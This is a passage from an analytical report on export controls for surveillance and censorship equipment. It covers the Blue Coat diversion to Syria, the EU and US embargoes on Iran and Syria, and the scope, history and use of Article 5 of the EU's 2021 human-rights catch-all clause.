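Companies had already withheld internet software and services from people in sanctioned countries. In May 2009, a month before the Iranian election, Microsoft switched off its instant-messaging service for users in Iran, Syria and three other countries under US sanctions. Google did not offer its Chrome browser for download in Iran until January 2011, and it continued to block addresses linked to the Iranian government as a condition of its licence. The embargo was supposed to put pressure on a government that cut its citizens off from the internet, but it also limited those citizens' access to internet tools.

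The Treasury addressed the problem by issuing a series of general licences, which companies can use without applying. The first, in March 2010, let companies offer Iranians free services such as email, chat and social networking, but did not cover paid services or hardware. General License D, issued on 30 May 2013, added paid services, software and consumer equipment, including phones, laptops and modems. The Treasury issued a revised version, D-1, in February 2014.

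In September 2022, the US Treasury issued General License D-2 after Mahsa Amini died in police custody and the Iranian authorities cut internet access during the resulting protests. The new license added videoconferencing, online maps and other services to those already covered, and clarified how it applied to cloud software. It also removed the condition that communications be "personal", which providers had struggled to verify.

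These licences generally exclude supplies to the Iranian government, so they too combine a list, a country and a test, in this case of the buyer. The EU annexes allow the export of a new, unlisted product to Iran unless another rule prohibits it, whereas the US embargo prohibits the export until the Treasury adds the product to its licences or someone obtains a specific licence. Communication tools change much faster than the Treasury has revised its licences.

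Permission also did not guarantee that companies would provide a service. GitHub, an American code-sharing site, restricted accounts in Iran in 2019, more than five years after D-1 was issued. It restored full service only in January 2021, after obtaining its own licence. A company that earns little from Iranian users has a strong reason to block them all if it would otherwise have to pay lawyers to interpret the exceptions.

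Permission to export to Syria was narrower and depended on individual applications. In a June 2013 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2013) confirmed that it could license telecommunications goods under existing waivers. The same page includes BIS's announcement of its largest case about internet filters in Syria.

### Blue Coat's filters in Damascus

Blue Coat Systems, of Sunnyvale, California, made appliances that stand between a network's users and the web. Companies bought them to block malware and keep employees off certain sites. In 2011 Telecomix, a loose network of internet activists, found Blue Coat appliances running on Syria's national network, and in October it published a large set of their log files.

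The logs showed how the Syrian authorities had configured the devices. *Censorship in the Wild* (2014), by Abdelberi Chaabane and colleagues, analysed the logs of seven devices and found that they blocked only about 1 percent of requests. Some of the rules were crude and blocked web addresses that contained words such as "proxy" or "israel", whatever the page was about.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed in November 2011 that Blue Coat appliances were on the network of the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. By then Blue Coat had acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were in Syria. The company said it had sent them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were for the Iraqi government. While in Syria, the devices had been contacting Blue Coat's servers.

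The distributor was Computerlinks FZCO, the Dubai arm of a German group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Computerlinks FZCO* (2013) describes three orders.

| Date of order | Devices | Buyer named to Blue Coat | Shipped to Dubai from | Sent on towards Syria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2010 | 8 | Iraq's Ministry of Telecom | Netherlands | 15 December 2010 |
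| 31 December 2010 | 6 | Iraq's Ministry of Telecom | United States | Three on 9 February and three on 26 May 2011 |
| 15 May 2011 | 5 | Liwalnet, an Afghan internet provider | Netherlands | 26 May 2011 |

The orders totaled 19 devices, which BIS valued at about $1.4 million with their software and related equipment. The last order came two months into the Syrian uprising. Around 6 April 2011, Computerlinks also gave technical support designed to help the Syrian user monitor individuals' browsing and stop people from getting around censorship, so the company could not have mistaken this customer for a business filtering its staff's web access.

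The devices were already on the US control list because of their encryption, not their ability to censor. Under that entry, exporting them to Syria required a licence, but exporting them to Iraq or Afghanistan did not. Computerlinks therefore avoided both the licence requirement and any official review of the sale by naming a different country as the destination.

Blue Coat's contract obliged Computerlinks to follow US export rules, and a clause written specially for this distributor required it to name the end user in every order. The managing director had also met a BIS compliance officer in November 2009 about another Blue Coat product. But every safeguard depended on the distributor answering honestly, and in its order BIS treated Blue Coat as the party that had been lied to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, concluded that vendors must identify the actual final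 purchaser, however many middlemen there are (EFF 2013). In this case, a telephone call to the ministry in Baghdad might have been enough to check who the purchaser was.

BIS announced the settlement on 25 April 2013. Computerlinks agreed to pay $2.8 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. It also had to commission three outside audits of its export compliance. It could keep trading in US goods as long as it paid and completed the audits. BIS had earlier put a person and a company in the United Arab Emirates on the Entity List over the same shipments, as the Export Law Blog noted.

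### What an embargo can do about resale

More than two years passed between the first transfer towards Syria and the fine, and the appliances were operating in the meantime. The embargo failed to keep them out, but it worked better as a basis for punishment. Computerlinks, its resellers and its freight forwarders discussed Syria openly in emails, shipping papers listed it as the destination, and the money came by wire from Syria. BIS therefore did not have to prove what the devices were doing there. Under a pure end-use rule, it would have needed evidence of the filtering itself, and that evidence existed in this case only because activists had obtained the logs.

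US law could apply to a company in Dubai because it covers the goods wherever they go. Blue Coat shipped 13 of the 19 devices from its facility in the Netherlands, and they were still subject to US rules. EU sanctions mainly cover people and territory under EU jurisdiction. An Italian exporter that sells to Syria through Dubai breaks the EU regulation, and so does anyone within the EU's jurisdiction who knowingly helps. A Dubai trader with no link to the EU can buy European equipment second-hand and send it to Damascus without breaking EU law.

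Blue Coat could do little once it found out. It said that it had cut off updates and support but could not disable the appliances remotely, and that they could go on filtering from lists stored on the device. Its best opportunity to act came earlier, when appliances supposedly in Baghdad requested updates from Syrian addresses, a clear warning that nobody seems to have been checking for. A rule requiring vendors to check where their devices connect from would have caught this diversion within weeks, although a careful buyer could hide the address or do without updates.

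Even perfect tracking would not stop a supplier from another country. In March 2012, a day before the EU adopted its Iranian clauses, Reuters reported that the Chinese company ZTE had sold Iran's main telephone company a system for monitoring phone and internet communications. The system was part of a contract worth nearly €100 million, and the equipment list included American products. The United States could act because of those products, and would have had much weaker grounds if the system had been built entirely from Chinese parts. In 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion over its sales to Iran and North Korea.

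### Where the embargoes stand in late 2026

The Iranian monitoring clauses have outlasted two reversals of policy because EU governments put them in the human-rights regulation, separate from the nuclear sanctions. In March 2012 the governments moved an existing ban on equipment for internal repression into that regulation from the nuclear sanctions, which they were about to rewrite, and added the new monitoring clauses alongside it. The human-rights regulation stayed in force when the EU lifted most of its nuclear sanctions in January 2016 under the agreement with Iran.

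France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the EU restored its own nuclear-related measures on 29 September. The EU's clauses on monitoring equipment had never been lifted. They depend on a separate decision that EU governments renew each April, and nothing in the nuclear measures repealed them, so they are very probably still in force.

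Syria is the harder case because the government that the embargo targeted, led by Bashar al-Assad, fell in December 2024. The EU suspended some sanctions in February 2025 but kept those on interception and surveillance software, EUbusiness reported. In May, the Council of the European Union lifted nearly all the economic measures. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1098* (2025) deletes 25 articles and eight annexes of the Syria regulation, covering areas such as oil, power plants and banknotes, but leaves Articles 4 and 5 and Annex V in place. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1096* (2025) likewise removes Articles 5 to 26 of the underlying decision but keeps Article 4, the ban on monitoring equipment.

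This was deliberate. In a statement that May, the Council of the European Union said that it would keep sanctions based on security grounds, including those on technology that might serve internal repression. The Council's *Council Decision amending Decision 2013/255/CFSP* (2026) extends the remaining sanctions to 1 June 2027 and does not change Article 4. EU governments adopted it on 18 May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *10 non-EU countries align with newly extended sanctions on Syria* (2026).

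The United States also eased its rules. President Donald Trump ended the main Syria sanctions programme in June 2025, and in September BIS began allowing most goods not on its control list into Syria without individual licences. Listed products, which had included the Blue Coat appliances, generally still needed a licence.

Under the surviving clauses, a European company that wants to help rebuild Syria's phone network still needs a licence for any DPI equipment in Annex V, whoever the customer is. Officials must refuse the licence only if "the Syrian regime" would use the equipment for monitoring, and it is unclear whom that phrase now covers. The EU's recent texts use "regime" for Assad's government and "transitional authorities" for its successor, so on a literal reading the duty to refuse may have lapsed with the old government. Officials could also take the word to mean whoever governs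 Syria. That reading fits the decision to keep the clause, but it would bar the new police from the interception tools that European police use every day.

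## The European Union's human-rights catch-all clause of 2021

The EU's embargoes on monitoring equipment cover only five countries. For unlisted surveillance products going anywhere else, the main EU control is Article 5 of the dual-use regulation that took effect on 9 September 2021. Article 5 combines end-use and item-based control. An exporter may need a licence because of what the buyer will do with a product, but only if the product is a cyber-surveillance item. The regulation defines these items by the purpose of their design, and equipment for blocking websites mostly falls outside that definition.

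### Article 5, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 5(1) of the European Union's regulation, a company needs a licence to export an unlisted cyber-surveillance item once its national authority informs it that the item is or may be intended for use in internal repression, or in serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), written for the Dutch foreign ministry, explains that the authority takes a formal decision and then sends the exporter a letter.

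Article 5(2) repeats the duty of an "aware" exporter to notify the authority, but it also refers to the exporter's "due diligence findings", which the older catch-all clause for weapons does not mention. According to van Daalen and colleagues, national governments infer from this phrase that exporters of cyber-surveillance items have a duty to investigate. But the exporter's threshold is higher than the authority's, because the words "or may be" appear in Article 5(1) and not in Article 5(2). A company that considers misuse merely possible therefore does not have to notify the authority.

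Article 5(3) lets a member state go further and require a licence whenever the exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use. The exporter must then apply for a licence without waiting for officials to decide whether one is required.

Under Articles 5(4) to 5(7), a state that imposes a licence requirement must tell its customs officers immediately. It must normally also tell the other states and the Commission which items and entities are involved, though it can withhold this if the transaction is sensitive. The other states have 30 working days to review the information, or up to 60 in exceptional cases, but they do not have to impose the same requirement.

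If all 27 member states notify the Commission that "essentially identical transactions" should need a licence, the Commission publishes the items in the Official Journal, with destinations where appropriate. The regulation defines these transactions as ones that involve the same end user or consignee and items with essentially the same technical characteristics. A single government can therefore keep a product off the public list, and any later change to an entry also needs the agreement of all 27.

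Before approving a sale, a state must check whether another state has refused an essentially identical one (Article 5(8)). States must exchange information securely (Article 5(9)) and consider proposing that published items be added to the international control lists (Article 5(10)). Article 5(11) preserves states' separate right to restrict exports under the EU's general trade rules.

Article 5 covers only exports. The regulation's controls on brokering, transit and technical assistance, in Articles 6 to 8, apply only to weapons-related and military uses. Unlike the Syria embargo, Article 5 therefore does not require a licence for engineers who travel to a country to configure a monitoring system. Estonian law goes further than the regulation and requires a licence to broker some unlisted items on human-rights grounds.

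### Where suspicion is enough

A European Union notice published on 8 May 2026 shows which states have used the option in Article 5(3). It also covers the equivalent option for the older catch-all clause on weapons and arms embargoes.

| Uses for which suspicion triggers a licence requirement | Member states |
| --- | --- |
| Weapons-related uses and repression | Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden; Belgium in part |
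| Weapons-related uses only | Austria, Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg |
| Neither | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain |

In six states, therefore, suspicion alone triggers a licence requirement when it concerns weapons but not when it concerns human-rights abuses. An Austrian company must apply for a licence if it suspects that its unlisted valves will go into a missile programme. If it suspects that its unlisted spying software will help a government find dissidents, it can ship the software without a licence unless the authority has written to it or it has become aware that the software will be used this way.

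Among the home countries of the companies behind the early surveillance scandals, Italy (Area) has adopted the suspicion standard for repression, while France (Qosmos), Germany (Siemens) and Finland (Nokia) have not.

The count of nine may be slightly too high. Most of the national provisions in the notice repeat the words about grounds for suspicion, but Bulgaria's only requires a licence where the conditions of Articles 4, 5, 9 or 10 are met, which adds little to the regulation itself. In Belgium, the rule applies in the Flemish and Walloon regions.

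### "Specially designed" for covert surveillance

Every trigger in Article 5 applies only to cyber-surveillance items. The regulation defines these as dual-use products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Such a product must do at least one of four things with the data in computer or telecom systems: monitor, extract, collect or analyse it.

According to recital 8 in the regulation's preamble, the risks arise particularly with items specially designed to enable intrusion or deep packet inspection (DPI) for the purpose of covert surveillance. The recital's next sentence says that items used for "purely commercial applications", such as marketing, network security and quality of service, generally do not pose such risks. Vendors usually market DPI for these commercial uses, so both sentences can apply to the same technology. Recitals create no duties of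 their own, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles. Van Daalen and colleagues think recital 8 explains little, since it mostly repeats the terms of the definition.

On 15 October 2024, the Council of the European Union approved guidelines that gave more detail. The European Commission published them the next day as *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024). They do not legally bind exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes, but a company would be unwise to ignore them.

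The guidelines explain "specially designed" in two sentences that set different tests. Under the first, an item qualifies if its technical features are suitable for covert surveillance and "objectively enable" it. Most DPI devices would pass that test, because a device that reads traffic to manage it could also be used to watch someone. The second sentence begins with "Therefore" and requires covert surveillance to have been the "main purpose" of the product's development and design. That requirement doesn't follow from the first sentence, and it excludes most of the items the first would include.

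The examples support the narrower reading. The guidelines exclude products for monitoring users' traffic, as well as routers and switches whose security functions are limited to running and maintaining the network. They still advise exporters to "remain vigilant" because of reports of misuse.

The rest of the definition would not exclude these products. An item needs only one of the four capabilities, and the guidelines' example of monitoring is an item that tracks file sizes or packet traffic. Surveillance is covert if people cannot objectively expect it, and subscribers rarely know that a DPI device is reading their packets. So for most DPI products, coverage depends only on why the developer made them.

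Van Daalen and colleagues had proposed a wider test three years earlier. They relied on 1996 drafting guidance for the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, under which an object is specially designed if its design includes "particular features to achieve some particular purpose". Under this test, a traffic-management product could qualify if it had even one minor feature built for secretly following individuals. They also reported that each member state was thought to be free to interpret "specially designed" for itself, and recommended a common interpretation across the EU.

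The guidelines supplied a definition, but a narrower one than the study wanted. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states and the Commission now decide case by case, in a Surveillance Technology Expert Group, whether an unlisted item meets the definition. The wording could change, since the European Commission (2026) announced in June that it had begun evaluating the whole regulation.

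### What the exporter has to know

According to the guidelines, awareness under Article 5(2) means "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse. A possibility of misuse, or a theoretical risk not based on the facts of the case, is not enough. The exporter must still take steps to learn enough to assess the risk. Unlike US law, which counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, the EU guidelines do not address the common situation in which an exporter has investigated and thinks misuse is likely but not certain.

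The forbidden uses are broad. The guidelines use the definition of internal repression in the EU's rules on arms exports, which covers torture, disappearances, arbitrary detention and "other major violations" of the rights in the main human-rights treaties. They list freedom of expression and the right to free elections among the rights that surveillance can violate. Violations usually count as serious if they are systematic or widespread, but a single one can count if it is severe enough. A finding by the United Nations or the Council of Europe helps to establish that violations are serious but is not essential.

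To apply all this, the guidelines recommend that an exporter should:

1. check whether the product is a cyber-surveillance item;
2. consider how someone could misuse it, alone or as part of a larger system;
3. look into the buyer, any resellers and the destination;
4. use the findings to prevent or reduce harm, if necessary by stopping the activity.

The guidelines list red flags for the second and third steps. The red flag for items that could help to "set up, customise or configure" an abusive system describes much of network vendors' ordinary work, including work on products that the main-purpose test excludes. But an exporter considers the red flags only after classifying the product in the first step. If the product is not a cyber-surveillance item, a red flag may be a good reason to decline the sale, but it does not change that classification.

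Businesses that commented on the draft guidelines in 2023 asked for practical examples and case studies. SIPRI found that the final version has no case studies, and exporters seemed unsure how to apply the clause.

### Three test sales

The three sales below are invented. The answers follow the main-purpose reading and assume that no other control applies.

| Sale | Cyber-surveillance item? | Licence needed under Article 5? |
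| --- | --- | --- |
| DPI system marketed for interception, sold to an interior ministry | Yes | Only if the authority requires one or, in the states that use Article 5(3), if the exporter suspects repression |
| Traffic-management product, sold to a state operator known to block news | No | No |
| DPI component, sold to a company that builds monitoring systems | Probably not | Probably not |

A French company offers an interception system that copies the traffic of selected subscribers without their noticing. Advertising this capability in the brochure is one of the red flags, and it is also good evidence of the product's main purpose.

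The company first has to check whether the system is on the EU control list. The entry for internet surveillance systems requires functions for searching by personal details and mapping contacts, and this product only copies traffic. But Van Daalen and colleagues argue that such interception equipment will usually count as a specially designed component of a listed system. If the French authority agrees, the company needs a licence and Article 5 does not apply.

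If the authority disagrees, the system is an unlisted cyber-surveillance item and the outcome depends on the ministry. Suppose the company knows that the ministry has jailed journalists based on intercepted messages and that it also hunts kidnappers. Under the guidelines, exporters should consider a buyer's record, but it is unclear when a bad record amounts to positive knowledge that the buyer intends to misuse the system. A careful company would notify the authority, but a less careful one could argue that it only had a suspicion, which creates no duty in France. In Italy, a company with the same information would have to apply for a licence.

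The sale is harder to classify if the buyer is a phone company and the interception function comes as a module of an ordinary mobile network. Lawful interception is covert by design, so the module's main purpose is arguably covert surveillance, while the network's main purpose is to carry calls and data. The classification depends on which of the two counts as the item. The guidelines say that the list entry for police monitoring software excludes interception equipment that a phone company runs on its own premises, but this exclusion doesn't settle whether Article 5 covers the equipment.

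An Irish company developed a traffic manager to relieve network congestion. The buyer is a state-owned operator that has blocked independent news sites for years, and its engineers have asked how many sites the product can block at once.

The exporter in this case knows how the product will be used. Years of systematic blocking could well count as a serious violation of freedom of expression, and the operator's link to a government with such a record is another red flag. But Article 5 does not apply, however clear the intended use, because the product is not a cyber-surveillance item. Ireland has adopted the suspicion standard, but that standard also covers only cyber-surveillance items, so even the Irish authority cannot use Article 5(1) to require a licence.

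To stop the sale, an official would have to show that the developer specially designed the product for covert surveillance. The official might point out that recital 8 refers to items "used for purely commercial applications", and that blocking newspapers for a government is not such an application. This argument has some force, since "used for" describes what the buyer does, not what the developer intended. But it only removes a reason for treating the product as harmless, and doesn't establish what the product was designed to do.

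The result could change if the Irish company agreed to customise the product by writing a program that secretly recorded which subscribers tried to open the banned sites. That program would have hardly any purpose except covert surveillance, so it might well be a cyber-surveillance item even though the product it runs on is not. A program that made the blocklist easier to update would not be one, although it would also fit the red flag about customising an abusive system.

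A German company makes software that identifies which application each connection belongs to. It sells mostly to makers of firewalls and phone-network equipment. A new customer outside the EU builds monitoring centres and wants to put the software into one it is selling to a foreign intelligence service.

SIPRI names DPI as an important type of component that the clause might cover. It points out that the guidelines apply the due-diligence steps to parts as well as finished systems, so a component sold as a civilian product might need a licence if someone later integrates it into a surveillance system. But SIPRI adds that the component itself must be specially designed for covert surveillance. Software developed for firewalls is unlikely to meet that condition. Under the guidelines, tools that simply monitor information systems are likewise not cyber-surveillance items, partly because they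 need other technology to be useful for surveillance, but a complete system that contains them may be.

In this example, the monitoring centre is exported under the rules of the integrator's country, so the EU controls neither the software nor the complete system. If the integrator were in Italy, the German company could normally deliver the software without a licence, and the Italian company would have to comply with Article 5 when it exported the monitoring centre.

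The answer is less clear if the German company adapts its software for the integrator, for example by adding a function that extracts email addresses. At some point the adapted version becomes a separate product with surveillance as its main purpose, but the guidelines don't explain how to tell when. It is also unclear how far beyond its own customer the company must check, though one red flag fits integrators well, namely that the buyer has previously exported surveillance items to countries where they contributed to repression.

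### Blocking and shutdowns

The traffic manager falls outside Article 5 partly because its developer had an innocent purpose. A product built from the start to block news would probably fall outside it too, because its purpose would be to keep people from reading something, and the definition requires surveillance of people. Blocking is also hardly covert, since readers usually notice it. They may blame a slowed site on their connection, but slowing a site is still not surveillance. Reading a site's name could arguably count as analysing data, but the analysis would still have to serve the surveillance of a person.

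The drafting history supports the same reading. The Commission's 2016 proposal covered tools for "incapacitating or damaging the targeted system" as well as for collecting data, but the final text dropped the quoted words. Van Daalen and colleagues conclude that jamming communications, distorting information and damaging systems all fall outside the definition. The deletion is decent evidence that jammers and destructive hacking tools are excluded. It is weaker evidence for network filters, because the deleted words concerned systems that someone had broken into, and an operator that filters its own network doesn't break into anything. However, the remaining words also give little support for including filters.

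The guidelines exclude mobile-phone jammers because they collect no data. Exporting a jammer still requires a licence because jammers, unlike network filters, have their own entry on the control list.

The clause is even less likely to cover network shutdowns. A government that wants to cut off a province on election day can order phone companies to switch off their masts or change their router settings. This requires no special product, and often no new one. Cutting off a province may violate the rights of far more people than spying on fifty activists, but only the spying is likely to involve an item that Article 5 covers.

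A member state that wanted to control blocking equipment would do better to use Article 9 of the same regulation. It lets a state ban exports of any unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, "for human rights considerations", even if the item was not designed for surveillance. The Netherlands used an earlier version of this power to control certain chemicals going to Iraq. If a state puts an item on its national list and the Commission publishes the entry, Article 10 lets authorities in other member states require a licence for it by writing to the exporter. They need only a human-rights concern about the item's use, a lower threshold than the serious violations in Article 5. The first state to act would still have to define the equipment without also covering every network operator's spam filter.

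## Legal certainty against flexibility: the dispute over the clause and its record of use

Germany had used this national power before Article 5 existed. In 2015, under the version then in force, it began to require licences for monitoring centres and data-retention systems, two kinds of surveillance equipment that were on no international list. The controls covered complete systems and technical assistance, so according to Bromley they might also apply to services for a system that a customer already had. The German government expected them to affect only a few companies, most of which already had to deal with export controls.

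A German company selling a monitoring centre no longer had to guess what a foreign police force would do with it. It needed a licence whatever the answer. But the rule covered only exports from Germany, and a competitor elsewhere in the EU could make the same sale without asking unless its own government had a similar rule. Germany said it would promote the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but by the end of 2017 the group had adopted neither. (The entry for police monitoring software, which covers some of the same ground, came later.)

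### What the Commission proposed in 2016

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 28 September 2016, combined a catch-all control with a new section of the EU control list, separate from the international lists. The new section contained Germany's two products, in Germany's wording, and the proposal would have let the Commission add others itself.

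A "targeted catch-all clause", which the Commission called an "emergency brake", covered everything else. It allowed an authority to require a licence for any unlisted dual-use item that might be for people complicit in serious human-rights violations during armed conflict or internal repression. An international institution, or a European or national authority, had to have identified the problem, and there had to be evidence that the proposed end user had already used this item or a similar one for such violations. The clause also covered terrorism, and exporters had an "obligation to exercise due diligence".

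This clause was wider than Article 5 in the respect that matters most for network equipment, because it applied regardless of what a product was designed for. In the earlier example of an Irish traffic manager, the Irish authority cannot require a licence under Article 5, but it could probably have required one under this clause if it had evidence that the state operator had used similar equipment for serious violations.

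The Commission also wanted licence requirements to be the same throughout the EU. Once one state required a licence, the others would have had 10 working days to object. If none did, all of them would have had to require a licence for "essentially similar transactions". If one did, the first state would have had to withdraw its requirement unless it claimed that its essential security interests were at stake. The proposal also removed each state's option to act on an exporter's suspicion and extended the human-rights controls to brokering, transit and technical assistance.

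A draft of the same European Commission proposal, leaked in July, named deep packet inspection (DPI) systems among its examples of cyber-surveillance technology, along with probes, biometrics and location trackers. Bromley reports that industry and several governments feared the effect on European technology companies, and all four examples were gone by September. The deletion probably mattered less than it seems, because the leaked definition covered only items "specially designed" for covert intrusion and the separate list never included DPI.

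### Who objected, and to what

Orgalime, an association of European engineering industries, argued that dual-use rules exist to protect national security and stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and questioned whether they were the best tool for protecting human rights. It saw no need for a stronger catch-all clause.

The September definition still included lawful-interception systems, which makers of phone networks have to supply or make room for in almost every network. The makers worried that any human-rights standard for exporting these systems could become a standard for exporting networks. By Bromley's count, three of the world's five network manufacturers were European and the other two, Huawei and ZTE, were Chinese, so a customer who could not buy from Europe could buy from China, perhaps with fewer safeguards.

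Critics raised a similar objection to the separate EU list. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, said that controls other countries did not share could make European companies less competitive. While Britain was still a member state, a House of Commons committee called the list a "significant departure" from the practice of copying international lists and doubted that the Commission should have the power to add to it.

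Rights groups generally welcomed the list, but some feared that the term "digital forensics" would cover tools that security researchers need. Access Now and other groups also wanted governments to be required to refuse a licence where there was a substantial risk of abuse, or where the destination had no adequate law on surveillance. The Greens in the European Parliament wanted a broad list that included technology for "censoring", which would have addressed blocking equipment directly.

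In October 2012 the Parliament asked, without success, for a catch-all clause limited to unlisted surveillance technology. Five years later its trade committee returned to that idea and voted to drop terrorism and all other dual-use items from the Commission's clause. It also voted to stop calling due diligence an "obligation", a word the foreign affairs committee wanted to keep.

Two of the opposing camps proposed lists. Digital Europe, a technology industry association, asked the EU to publish a list of excluded end users. The Greens wanted to limit exports to a short list of stable democracies. With either list, an exporter would have known in advance whether it could make a sale, though the Greens' list would have ruled out sales to most of the world.

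### What survived in 2021

The reform was still unfinished in October 2020, when *EU Dual Use Reform*, a German industry paper, attributed the delay to wide differences between the Commission, the Parliament and the member states. The EU adopted the regulation in May 2021.

| Issue | Commission's proposal, September 2016 | Regulation of 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlisted items covered | All dual-use items | Cyber-surveillance items |
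| Evidence that the buyer has misused similar items | Required | Not required |
| Terrorism | Covered | Not covered by Article 5 |
| Separate EU list | Monitoring centres and data-retention systems | None |
| Exporter's suspicion | No longer a trigger | A trigger if the member state chooses |
| One state's licence requirement | Binds the others unless a state objects | Each state decides for itself |
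| Brokering and technical assistance for repression | Covered | Not covered by EU-wide rules |

Those who wanted a narrower clause got most of what they asked for on items, and governments kept their discretion. Supporters of the clause also gained, because authorities can act on a risk of repression without first proving that the buyer has carried out repression before. This helps when a customer is new or has hidden its record. The Parliament also won a requirement to publish figures on surveillance exports. These appear annually, although Bernd Lange, a German member, had told the Parliament in 2018 that it wanted them quarterly.

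The EU list would have given exporters more certainty than any other part of the proposal. Industry associations that complained about uncertainty still opposed it, because they wanted clear rules that also bound their foreign competitors, and only an international list offers both. Once the EU list was dropped, the vendor of an unlisted interception product had only the general clause to work with.

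Rights groups did not get the duty to refuse licences. Under Article 15 of the regulation, authorities deciding on a licence "take into account" human rights and other considerations, which is much weaker than the duty to refuse in the Syria and Iran embargoes.

### The case for certainty

Suppose a foreign police force orders unlisted interception software from a company with 20 employees. The company's export manager has to decide whether the product is a cyber-surveillance item, whether the police are likely to misuse it, and whether that misuse would be a serious violation of human rights. Bromley notes that even specialists do not agree on exactly what counts as a serious violation or as internal repression. The Finnish government warned in 2016 that smaller companies in particular might struggle to tell when the proposed clause applied.

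The Federation of German Industries (BDI) pointed out that the proposal left the due-diligence obligation undefined, although breaking export law can lead to prison. Under a basic principle of criminal law, people should be able to find out what is forbidden before they act. With a list, a company can find out by comparing its product with the entry or asking the authority to do so.

Vague wording also leads countries to apply the same rule differently. BDI expected this, and Bromley observes that it had already happened with the older catch-all clauses for weapons, despite years of work on shared practice. The meaning of "aware" in Article 5 is a current example. The EU guidelines require "positive knowledge", but a leaflet from Germany's export authority, which Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) quotes, warns that wilfully ignoring an obvious sign of misuse may be "tantamount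 to awareness". A company that avoids asking questions may therefore face a greater legal risk in Germany than the EU guidelines suggest.

Finally, careful companies may do more than the law requires. The European Chemical Industry Council predicted that they would apply for extra licences or stop selling certain goods to certain regions.

The argument about criminal penalties is strongest against the suspicion standard. Under the ordinary rule in Article 5(2), the offence is failing to report an intended misuse that the company knows about. The definition of the product remains unclear, but the knowledge requirement gives a manager who honestly misjudges a difficult case a good defence.

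### The case for flexibility

A list can only cover products that officials know about and have agreed to control. Reports about European surveillance equipment in the Middle East appeared in 2011, but the EU's entry for internet surveillance systems did not take effect until 31 December 2014. In that time a new government could have come to power, bought a complete system and started using it.

International agreement takes time because any Wassenaar member can block a new entry, and human rights make agreement harder. Bromley explains that states had justified the existing surveillance entries on national security grounds, and that it was unclear whether the group could list products such as monitoring centres for human-rights reasons alone. Some members would probably have opposed it. The Commission later tried to get around such delays. According to its report on 2024, its white paper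 of January 2024 proposed adding items to the EU list that the international groups had not controlled because they were slow to decide. This revived the idea of an EU list that goes beyond the international ones, though for dual-use items in general.

Companies can also design products to fall outside a control list. A vendor could leave out the contact-mapping function, without which the internet surveillance entry does not apply, and let a local company add it. A clause based on end use would still apply because the customer's purpose has not changed.

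Article 5 keeps only part of this advantage. It applies to new products without waiting for Wassenaar, but its "specially designed" test still leaves out most traffic-management products. Exporters therefore lack the clear answer that a list would give them, and officials still cannot act on the buyer's purpose alone. Neither camp would probably have chosen this combination if it had written the clause alone.

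Nor does a list always provide certainty, as the dispute over intrusion software showed.

### Whether guidance can do the work of a list

In 2016 the Commission promised guidelines on the catch-all clause and said it would try to have them ready when the regulation took effect. It published them in October 2024, three years after that date.

General guidance can settle what a term means, and the guidelines more or less did this for "specially designed". But they lack the case studies that businesses had asked for. One worked example about a traffic-management product for a state operator that blocks news could have answered a question that many network vendors share. Examples are less useful for deciding what a company knows about a particular buyer, because the facts differ each time. Examples might also show vendors how to describe a product so that it stays outside the clause, but the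 main-purpose test already shows them how.

Advance rulings would be more precise. Article 5(2) provides something close to this, because an exporter that reports a concern gets a decision on whether it needs a licence. Some companies may welcome this. Bromley cites a European vendor of network surveillance systems that thought being under export controls made its own government more likely to support it politically and economically if it had to cancel a contract. But the decision helps only the company that asks for it, and only in one country.

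The EU's Surveillance Technology Expert Group already considers whether individual unlisted products meet the definition. If it published its conclusions with a technical description and no company names, they would gradually form a list of examples that everyone could use, without requiring agreement at Wassenaar.

Publishing refusals would show which buyers officials consider too dangerous, but the Commission's reporting guidelines of January 2024 do not provide for this. They keep the figures for products and destinations separate and give only EU totals for approvals and refusals. The Commission says combined figures could reveal exporters' identities or undercut refusals, presumably because a competitor could use them to find a customer.

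Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation itself calls for data on items, issuing states and destinations, and that the figures contain no company names. It has the better argument on the text of the law. The Commission's worry is still real when a country has only one or two exporters, and Human Rights Watch itself used national figures to point to a Bulgarian company as a possible supplier. But it's less clear why the public should not know which companies sell spying tools to governments, and publishing refusals after a delay of a year or two would make them less useful to competitors.

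### The figures for 2024

According to the European Commission, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, for 71 destinations.

| Type of item | Applications |
| --- | --- |
| Telecommunications interception systems | 233 |
| Communication monitoring software | 46 |
| Intrusion software | 18 |
| All others (by subtraction) | 23 |

Authorities issued 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4 percent of the applications they decided. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20, or nearly 6 percent. According to figures Bromley cites, 17 member states issued 317 licences for three types of surveillance technology and refused 14 between the beginning of 2014 and early 2017, again about 4 percent. The 2021 reform doesn't seem to have made refusals noticeably more common.

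Refusal rates can be low even when officials are strict, because exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal, and officials may discourage a sale before anyone applies. But Bromley also reports that 30 percent of the licences in the earlier period were for countries that the research group Freedom House classed as "not free". No one can make a similar calculation from the new figures, because the Commission does not match approvals to destinations.

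The totals also show little about Article 5 because they combine listed and unlisted items. The text of the Commission's report does not give the number of licence requirements, notifications or refusals under the clause. Going by the table, at most 23 applications, or 7 percent, can have been for unlisted products, if the three named types consist of listed products and each application concerned one type. The real number is probably lower, since internet surveillance systems and some forensic tools are also on the list.

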